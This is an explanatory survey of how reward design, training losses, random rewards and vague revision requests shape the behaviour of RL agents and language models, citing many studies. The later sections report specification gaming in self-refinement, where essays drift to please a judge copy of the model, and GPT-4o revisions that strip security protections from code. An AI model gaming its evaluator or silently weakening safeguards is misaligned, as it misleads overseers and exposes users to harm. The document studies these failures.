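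Individual shaping rewards can still look like survival bonuses even when they don't favour staying. Suppose the potential is minus the number of moves left to the door, which is −5 on the first square. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still there receives 0.05 on every step forever. After discounting, those rewards total 5, the same as the shaping rewards a robot collects by walking out.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward lacking this form can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore has to use a potential to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But this kind of shaping can't correct a reward that already favours the wrong policy. If a survival bonus makes pacing the best policy, pacing will still be best after shaping.

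### Rewards for the absorbing state

A designer can remove a survival bonus by changing what happens after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator also score the absorbing state, which the agent stays in once the episode is over. They added an input to each state that is 1 after the episode has ended and 0 before, and included absorbing steps in both the expert's and the agent's data. If the expert finishes and the agent doesn't, the absorbing state counts as expert-like and earns a positive reward r on every step after the end. Finishing is then worth an extra γr/(1 − γ), which is on the same scale as the reward for staying. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both of its tasks from the human demonstrations.

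The repair sends every ending to the same absorbing state, so in the lava world an agent that burns up collects the same reward afterwards as one that reaches the goal. At γ = 0.99, that reward adds up to 99 times its per-step value, which can easily outweigh the rewards from the few steps that separate a good ending from a bad one. In the world with four doors, the method succeeded in 26% of runs, about as often as opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm and only three random seeds, so the exact figures may not carry over to the original, but the original would still assign the same later reward to good and bad endings.

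Another drawback is that someone has to add the absorbing state to the environment. Jena and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if the developer can only send actions to the environment and receive the results.

### Reward models that favour long answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and finishes by producing a special end marker, so continuing means writing more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the benefit of training on human preferences comes from length. They used reward models to train 7-billion-parameter language models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered from the web, with human ratings), Stack (technical questions with upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with preferences generated by a language model).

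| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Training pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between the reward model's score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate against the untrained starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
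| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The second row comes from sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from answers moving into longer bins. On Stack, a larger share of the gain occurred within bins, perhaps because answers there were already close to the length limit.

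The third and fourth rows suggest that the reward models exaggerated a fairly weak pattern in the data. Singhal and colleagues found that the models had low confidence on most training examples, and that where their confidence was high, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when it was the wrong choice.

The last row comes from an experiment that replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The formula scored an answer by how close it came to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, so unlike a pure survival bonus it gave the model no reason to keep writing indefinitely. This worked about as well as training with a real reward model. Language models judged the results by comparing answers, and they may favour length themselves, but they did not choose on length alone. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons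 on WebGPT, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training.

Attempts to correct the bias had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that longer answers were no more likely to win than shorter ones. On Stack this worked well, cutting answers to 148 tokens and beating the standard method in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT the balanced reward model was right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and on RLCD its scores still correlated with length at 0.62. Subtracting points for long answers stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

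Newer reward models don't all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise, and one of them scored 81% in that case and 56% when the correct answer was verbose. A correction that suppressed the length signal raised that model's 56% to 76%, but it left DeBERTa at about 46% in both cases, slightly below chance.

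Language models that act as judges vary in a similar way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five preferred padded answers to the originals, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. A developer who trains on such scores could therefore reward either padding or brevity, depending on which model is the judge.

### Length bias in the GRPO training loss

Developers can avoid reward models by training on questions with checkable answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A popular method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to each question, then calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, the advantage is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The training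 loss then divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer.

A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore receives a push of −0.01 on each token, while one of 1,000 tokens receives only −0.001. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. The bias comes from how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, not from the reward itself, which is 0 for a wrong answer of any length.

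This mattered because the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had grown longer during GRPO training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the loss could explain some of the growth. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without hurting accuracy.

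They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not divide by length, and found the division in all five. They guess that programmers copied it from the first stage of language-model training, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

Researchers disagree about how much the division matters in practice. After 100 steps of GRPO training, *R²PO* (2026) measured an increase from 281 to 295 tokens in wrong answers to school mathematics problems, while right answers stayed at 212. The change is small, and the sample was only 100 problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the effect on GRPO minor because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a much larger effect in a related method, GSPO, which discards more of the updates from wrong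 answers. The remaining updates favour short right answers, and in their experiment GSPO's answers shrank while GRPO's grew under otherwise identical settings. However, GSPO's answers grew when the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training questions.

*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when right answers are already longer than wrong ones. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, because Liu, Chen and colleagues compare long wrong answers with short wrong answers, while *Cliff* adds up the pushes toward longer or shorter answers across the whole group. By its rule, a model whose wrong answers are longer should learn to write less overall. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), which trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, found that wrong answers were longer, so any growth in length there would need another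 explanation.

The correction can introduce its own bias. Without division by answer length, every token in the group has equal weight, so if wrong answers are on average twice as long as right ones, they have twice the influence on the update. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Equal weight per token gave lower final accuracy than GRPO's original rule in three of the four comparisons. The paper's own method averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers of each kind. It had the highest final accuracy in three of the four comparisons, though in two of those it led the next best rule by only about 0.3 percentage points.

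## Learning from feedback that carries no information

If an agent's actions can't end the run, a survival bonus contains no information about which actions are better. Neither does a reward decided by a coin toss. Agents trained on such rewards can still change a great deal.

### A constant reward and two actions

Suppose the corridor robot can only turn left or right, and earns 1 point either way. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and it turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. After each turn, the simplest policy-gradient method adds to θ the reward multiplied by 1 − p if the robot turned left, or by −p if it turned right. (A step size would normally multiply this too, but here it is 1.) The robot turns left with probability p, so

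average change in θ = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0

Each update is nonzero, even though the average is zero. If the first turn is to the left, the probability of turning left rises from 50% to 62%. A second left turn raises it to 71% and a third to 76%. The same numbers apply to turning right if the first three turns are to the right. Each turn makes another in the same direction more likely, so the chance that the first three turns all go the same way is 44%, compared with 25% for a fair coin.

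The policy therefore drifts at random, and more slowly near either extreme. When p is 99%, the robot turns right about once in 100 turns, and that turn only lowers p to 97%. Given unlimited time, the policy would always drift back, but an observer who stopped watching at this stage would see what looks like a firm preference for left.

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline removes the effect completely. Every reward is 1, so the difference is always 0 and the policy never changes. A constant reward can therefore produce either an arbitrary habit or no learning at all, depending on a detail of the algorithm that the designer may never have connected with the goal.

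Researchers usually use a baseline to make updates less noisy. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it also affects how soon an agent commits to one action. In the paper's simplest example, one action earns 1 and the other 0. With a baseline of −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so the method reinforces whichever action the agent takes. The experiment used natural policy gradient, a variant that in effect divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action, and larger step sizes made this more common.

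They also proved that the agent in this example may choose the worse action forever. The proof requires only that the repeated action keep earning more than the baseline, so it also covers a constant reward of 1 with no baseline. It doesn't cover the simpler method used for the robot above, whose updates shrink as the policy approaches certainty.

In a second example, three actions earned 1, 0.7 and 0. Chung and colleagues compared a higher and a lower baseline that made the updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, some runs quickly settled on the action worth 0.7. With the higher one, all 15 runs reached the best action, because an action that scores below the baseline becomes less likely and the agent goes on trying others. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses this using the "committal rate", which measures how quickly the probability of choosing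 any other action shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same one. Making the agent keep trying every action with a sufficiently high probability also works, as Chung and colleagues proved.

### Pigeons fed by the clock

Psychologists had studied a similar problem in animals long before. B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) described eight hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree on every instance. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

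Skinner's explanation was much like the account of the robot's drift. A bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food appeared, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. The interval between feedings matters because unrewarded repetitions weaken the habit. Fifteen seconds worked well and one minute much less well, although an established habit could survive longer gaps.

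One bird also acquired two different habits on the same schedule. The first began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and, after many hours of feeding at one-minute intervals, became a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 more times before it more or less gave up. The hop came back when he fed the bird by the clock again. But after he extinguished the hop a second time and resumed feeding, the bird started walking about the cage instead, and the hop never returned.

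Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) reinterpreted the experiment using what Timberlake and Lucas (1985) call the stimulus-substitution hypothesis. It holds that signs that food is coming begin to trigger behaviour that food itself triggers, such as pecking. Accidental reinforcement should give different birds different habits, while stimulus substitution should give most birds similar, food-related ones. The variety that Skinner reported favours accidental reinforcement, though one of the six birds did make pecking movements towards the floor. Skinner also conceded that the schedule was not wholly neutral, since pigeons tend to do a limited range of things 15 seconds after eating. Under both explanations, the food does not specify the behaviour. They differ in how much they attribute to accident and how much to the animal's existing tendencies, and researchers now disagree about language models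 in much the same way.

### Random rewards for language models

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, cannot remove the effect of a reward that varies at random. If a coin toss decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.5 or −0.5. In GRPO, which compares answers within a group, four answers to a question might receive advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The opposite result, −1, −1, +1 and +1, is equally likely, so each answer's advantage averages zero. But each update uses only one of these results, so it still changes the model.

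*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with several rewards. A spurious reward is one unrelated, or even opposed, to whether the answer is correct. It tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in percentage points |
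|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information. The format reward trains the model to present its answer properly, and the "incorrect" reward favours wrong answers that the model was already likely to give, whose reasoning may be partly sound. The random reward gave similar gains when the probability of a reward was 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. At a probability of 0, every answer received the same reward and the model did not change, as expected from the example of the robot with a baseline.

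The results did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with spurious rewards, and OLMo models improved significantly only with correct ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit depended on the test. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

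A model can still learn from rewards that are often wrong, provided they are right more often than not. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to write short programs and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers. If this happens with probability q, the average training signal is 1 − 2q times its normal strength, which is 40% at q = 0.3 and zero at q = 0.5. The final score stayed within about two points of the error-free result up to q = 0.3, then fell substantially at 0.4 and above. Purely random rewards leave no average signal, so the gains in Qwen2.5-Math need another explanation.

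### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of each token. In a typical setting, the rule stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by a fifth. A probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this favours whatever the model was already likely to do, even when rewards are random.

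For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit was to reason by writing Python code, without being able to run it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Using code more often cannot account for the whole gain from random rewards. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of that gain.

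Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested the clipping explanation by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved under random rewards without clipping, and its score sometimes fell with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. Clipping made the model's answers more predictable, but greater predictability did not reliably improve accuracy. Clipping is therefore not necessary for the gains, though it may still affect how stable training is.

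Some of the apparent gain may also come from how researchers measured the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and argue that the papers understated how good the models were before training. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that even an irrelevant one could sometimes produce a high starting score.

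### Memorised answers

If a model has already seen the test questions, training might only make it better at recalling the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards brought steady improvement, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

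Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math assigned increasingly high probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems, but lower probability to the full text of the problems. Llama assigned lower probability to both. They also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original, one layer at a time, and traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's performance on the contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

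Yan and colleagues give good evidence that recall contributes to the gains on MATH-500, but they assumed part of their conclusion. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this could also happen if the model had learned to reason or present its answers better. On a test without leaked questions, they found a small gain, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better or to use abilities it already had.

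### Stronger models and random rewards

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how often the model is right before training. With random rewards, a wrong answer may earn a point and a right one may not. They measure the damage as the credit that right answers lose compared with training on correct rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are right,

average damage = n(G − n)/G

In a group of 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models are damaged less and are more likely to improve.

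Their experiments partly support this. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When they trained the 7B model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much, but two stronger models improved steadily early in training. However, the Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues report that both the model and its teacher came from models with signs of contamination on MATH-500.

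The average damage in the formula is exactly the total credit that right answers would have received from correct rewards, so random rewards give right answers an average credit of zero, however strong the model is. A strong model has less credit to lose and should fluctuate less, but the formula doesn't identify anything that would improve it.

Equal and opposite changes to a parameter can have unequal effects on behaviour, which may be one source of a push. Suppose the robot turns left with a probability of 12%, so that θ is −2. Raising θ by 1 increases the probability to 27%, and lowering it by 1 reduces it to 5%. The average of the two is 16%, so a change that is zero on average has made the rare action more common. Starting from 88%, the same calculation gives an average of 84%. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the general version of this effect in *Probe with Participation Trophies*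 and point out that it can improve or worsen performance. The size and direction of the random changes depend on the model and the prompts it answers, and their experiments varied both.

### The same answers and rewards, but different models

Mao and colleagues used two saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had published copies from throughout its training. The earlier version came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a selected mixture that included mathematics problems. Each version wrote four answers to each of 500 newly generated arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned rewards by coin toss. They then trained both versions on each set of answers, with the same rewards and without clipping.

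| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Starting score | Mean gain over 16 runs, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The best final scores were not typical. In the second row, nine of the 16 runs ended below their starting score, and without the run that reached 80% the mean gain would have been only 0.4 points. In the last row, however, 13 of the 16 runs improved. Only one of the six statistical tests that Mao and colleagues planned remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later version changed more than the earlier one, in either direction, when both learned from the earlier version's answers.

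Chen and colleagues' account can't explain a difference between models that learned from the same answers, because the same number of wrong answers earned a reward in both cases. It may still help explain why the later version gained more from its own answers than from the earlier version's. Memorising particular test questions is also an unlikely cause, since the problems were new, although the later version had practised similar ones.

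But the scores depended on more than arithmetic, because the earlier version often answered a question and then invented another, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented one. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier version's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, well above the later version's 14.5%. On this measure, random rewards lowered the earlier version's score to 29% or 21%, depending on whose answers it learned from, and raised the later version's to 38% or 39%. So the earlier version did respond to training, but mostly by getting worse. Some of the change in both versions was probably in when they stopped writing or how they presented an answer.

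Mao and colleagues also trained many OLMo-2 versions in the ordinary way, with each model learning from its own new answers. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. The version from 5 billion tokens later gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, because four of its eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%. The gain didn't persist through that later stage of training, where the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8 and exceeded 10 points for only three of the 12 versions.

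### Training with and without the mathematics instruction

To see what the prompts contributed, Mao and colleagues took the last of these versions, which scored 20.5% on the arithmetic test, and trained it with random rewards on five kinds of prompt. Four began with an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The instruction was followed by an arithmetic question, the same question with its words shuffled, an unrelated exam question without numbers, or random tokens. The fifth kind was only random tokens. The test always used real arithmetic questions with the instruction.

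| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and arithmetic questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and shuffled questions | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
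| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With random tokens as the content, the instruction made large score changes possible but did not usually improve the score. Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than 10 points, compared with none without it, but the average score with the instruction fell by 3 points. The model trained without it changed internally by a similar amount, with little effect on its arithmetic. The comparison doesn't isolate the instruction perfectly, because the researchers also removed digits and words such as "solve" and "answer" from the random tokens in the last condition.

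The same experiment on two other models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 44% and averaged 51% after training with the instruction and random tokens, with a best score of 91.5%. Without the instruction it averaged 46%. Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 25.5%, averaged 17% with the instruction and 20% without it, although one run with the instruction reached 64%.

These results suggest that the direction of learning depends mostly on what the model can already do and which of those abilities the prompt brings out. An instruction to solve a maths problem leads the model to attempt arithmetic even when no problem follows, so the updates strengthen or weaken ways of doing arithmetic at random. The reward keeps the model changing but does not preserve good results. One run on unrelated questions reached 86% by step 300 but finished at 22.5%. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues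 gave five runs correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random rewards afterwards. Two scored 78.5% and 90.5% at step 100, then ended at 1% and 3%.

A person who keeps the best run also supplies some direction. To find the best of the 32 runs with the instruction and random tokens, someone had to check the models' answers against the correct ones. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of N runs adds at most log₂ N bits of information. For 32 runs that is only 5 bits, but the chosen run scored 68.5% when the average was 17.5%.

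## What happens when the only feedback is "make it better"

A user who replies "make it better" asks for a change without naming the quality that should change. Unlike random rewards, which change a model's parameters, this feedback changes only the text the model works from. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found requests for revision in about 10% of 159,134 user queries to ChatGPT, although some of those users did say what was wrong.

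In most experiments, a script sends "make it better" after every draft, good or bad, so the message contains no information about the draft. A person who read the draft and sent the same reply would at least convey that it fell short. Without that information, the model's existing tendencies determine how it revises. If it tends to treat longer text as better, perhaps because its training favoured length, it will add text in each round and start the next round from the longer version.

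A simple calculation shows what this can do to correct answers. Suppose that in each round the model spoils 10% of its right answers and corrects 5% of its wrong ones. If x is the share of answers that are right, then

next x = 0.9x + 0.05(1 − x)

Wherever x starts, it moves towards 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or 33%. After 11 rounds, a model that started at 90% is down to 43%, and one that started at 7% is up to 29%. The same revision behaviour can therefore make good first drafts worse and bad ones better. If a reliable test stopped the revision at the first right answer, no right answers would be lost, and the second model would reach 47% rather than 29%.

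### Twelve turns of vague and specific feedback

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) compared vague and specific requests over 12 turns. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on 50 problems in each of three domains: scientific ideas, Python code for data analysis, and hard competition mathematics. The model received the problem on the first turn, then only its previous answer and a fixed request on each later turn. The vague requests were "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it". The specific ones asked for more novel or more practical ideas, faster or more readable code, and either more detail on each mathematical step or an alternative method.

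For ideas, the researchers measured the share of two- and three-word phrases that had not appeared in earlier turns. On turn 12, after repeated requests to "improve it", this share was 80% for Claude but only 5% for Llama, which mostly repeated itself. When the request was "refine it" instead, ideas stayed closer to the original, and Claude's share of new phrases fell to 65%.

Specific requests moved ideas in the intended direction, sometimes too far. One of Claude's ideas began as a swarm of small sensors to map ocean currents. When repeatedly asked to make it "more novel and surprising", Claude proposed engineered plankton on turn 2 and quantum-entangled organisms on turn 3, and by turn 12 it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A Gemini model that scored the ideas out of 10 raised the idea's originality score from 6 to 9 and cut its feasibility score from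 5 to 1. The request was for more novelty and surprise, with no limit and no mention of feasibility.

On coding tasks, Claude and GPT-OSS passed the most tests on turn 1, before any feedback. Their pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by turn 4, while their programs grew longer. By turn 12, Claude's code was 24 to 44 times its original length after vague requests, compared with about 10 to 14 times after specific ones. Specific requests could also damage qualities they did not mention. When asked for speed, Claude dropped from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10 on keeping the code in proportion to the problem.

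Mathematics went the other way. Averaged over all the requests, Claude's accuracy rose from 32% to 45% and Llama's from 7% to 41%, with most of the newly solved problems appearing on turns 8 to 12. Llama's final accuracy depended heavily on the request:

| Request | Llama's accuracy on turn 12 |
|---|---|
| Elaborate on each step | 82% |
| Make it better | 44% |
| Improve it | 34% |
| Give an alternative method | At most 22% |
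| Refine it | At most 16% |

Asking for elaboration also took Claude to 76% and GPT-OSS to 74%. Javaji and colleagues suggest that explaining each step makes a model explore more of the reasoning and eventually find the correct path. But only 1% of the phrases in Llama's elaborated answers were new by turn 12, which is hard to reconcile with so many late discoveries. A Gemini model was given the correct solution and graded all 12 attempts together, and it may have been too generous to long answers. Someone would need to check the final answers by another method before relying on the 82%.

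Vague requests could also make a model abandon a right answer. In one problem, the correct condition was that n must be at least 14. Claude started with 15, corrected this to 14 on turn 3 and kept it through turn 6. It then returned to 15 and defended it until the end. The request to improve the solution was the same whether the solution was right or wrong.

### The missing task statement

Vague feedback may not be the only cause of the collapse in code, because the model no longer had the original problem after the first turn. Javaji and colleagues left it out deliberately, to test whether models could stay on course without a reminder. But unit tests require particular names, inputs and outputs, and a model that no longer has these requirements may break them while tidying the code. The later prompts in the ideas task also left out a requirement, the first prompt's limit of 200 words per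 idea. In the runs that asked for novelty, Llama's last answer was on average more than 16 times as long as its first.

Claude's pass rate also fell from 90% when it was asked specifically for faster code, so vagueness cannot explain the whole decline. But losing the task did not always ruin the code. In one run with "make it better", the program passed its tests on 10 of the 12 turns and failed on the other two because of an undefined function name and an unclosed string.

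*RefineBench* is a useful comparison because its models kept the original question. Lee and colleagues gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including law and the humanities, and scored each answer against a checklist of about 10 items. Without guidance, most models barely changed over five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. This fits the idea that the missing task caused much of the decline in the coding experiment. But *RefineBench* used different problems and fewer turns, and its models could choose to stop revising. Separating the effect of the missing task from that of the vague feedback would require repeating the 12-turn coding experiment with the task restated each time.

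### Repeated revision and code security

People who ask a model to improve code usually don't mention security, although they would not want to lose it. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with 10 secure programs in C and Java and had GPT-4o revise each one 10 times under four kinds of request. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs and counted vulnerabilities with a static analyser, a program that searches code for known patterns of error.

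| Request to GPT-4o | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Runs that ended with more vulnerabilities in Chen and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Vague improvement | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

Requests for new features did more harm than vague requests in both experiments, probably because they added more code in which something could go wrong. In the first experiment, requests for speed were also worse than vague ones, and in one case GPT-4o removed a memory-safety check in the first round to make the code faster. Naming a goal helps with that goal, but it can encourage a model to sacrifice things the request doesn't mention.

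GPT-4o received only vague requests to improve one program, which at first built its database queries safely. By the second round, the model had simplified the queries and removed the protection that kept user input separate from database commands. By the tenth, the code had several places where an attacker could insert commands.

Starting with secure code makes decline easier to find, because the number of vulnerabilities can't fall below zero. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) started instead with code written by five models, much of it insecure. Over three rounds of reviewing and revising their own work, the models raised the share of secure programs from 70.7% to 79.4%. The first round produced 6.0 of those 8.7 percentage points, and later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs.

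The size of the problem also depends on the model and on how researchers count. In Chen and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, only 4% to 11% of runs ended with more critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. The GPT-4o figures include minor vulnerabilities, so comparing them with these results doesn't show whether the newer models were safer. A separate review by Claude Opus 4.5 found more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, after 43% to 53% of the runs with those three models.

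Adding an automatic check made the objective more definite but did not fully solve the problem, because the check covered only part of what the user wanted. When GPT-5 Nano's revisions had to pass the static analyser, the analyser found no overall increase in serious vulnerabilities, but the share of runs in which Claude found more hidden security problems rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. For example, a model asked to simplify some code deleted a function that validated user input, and the analyser had no rule against that.

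### A model that judges its own revisions

A model given a vague request can work from its own criticism instead. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model edit college application essays while another copy scored them and suggested changes. Both copies had a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. This goal was less vague than "make it better", but the model still had to decide what good style meant. Three people independently scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of edits.

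With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores over five rounds, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar, but on the other qualities the human scores either stopped improving after the first round or declined towards the end. This was specification gaming without any training, because the essays changed to suit the judge while the model's parameters stayed the same.

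The inflated scores came partly from the shared conversation. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the rest of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the editing history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' was no longer statistically significant. The effect was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores for its essays were rising again by the end. Both models are now old, so the experiment shows one way self-refinement can fail, but not how often current models fail this way.

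*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared techniques for improving code from current models, using the same number of model calls for each. One alternative to self-refinement was best-of-n sampling, which generates several separate answers and uses a scoring program to pick one. With budgets of 4 to 16 calls, it matched or beat self-refinement in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on each measure that the scoring program did not directly optimise. Much of the apparent benefit of self-refinement may therefore come from the extra computation. However, best-of-n had an advantage because its scoring program used a static analyser, which added information from outside the model.

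### Feedback that identifies the problem

Models revise much better when they are told what is wrong. In the guided version of *RefineBench*, Lee and colleagues told each model which checklist items its last answer had missed. By the fifth turn, most of the larger models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of almost 80 percentage points. Ordinary feedback would achieve less, because these hints came from the same checklist used to score the answers.

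Earlier work on code had found the same bottleneck. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes a study by Olausson and others in which models made only modest gains by repairing their own programs, because they gave themselves poor feedback. Human feedback helped much more.

Useful feedback can also come from running a program. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had eight models answer questions about company reports and supply code for their calculations. Self-criticism did not improve the answers. But the models also saw the results of running their code, and the share of GPT-4o's code that ran successfully rose from 26% to 30%. Feedback from a stronger model helped a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but not a 1-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smaller model could not use the advice.

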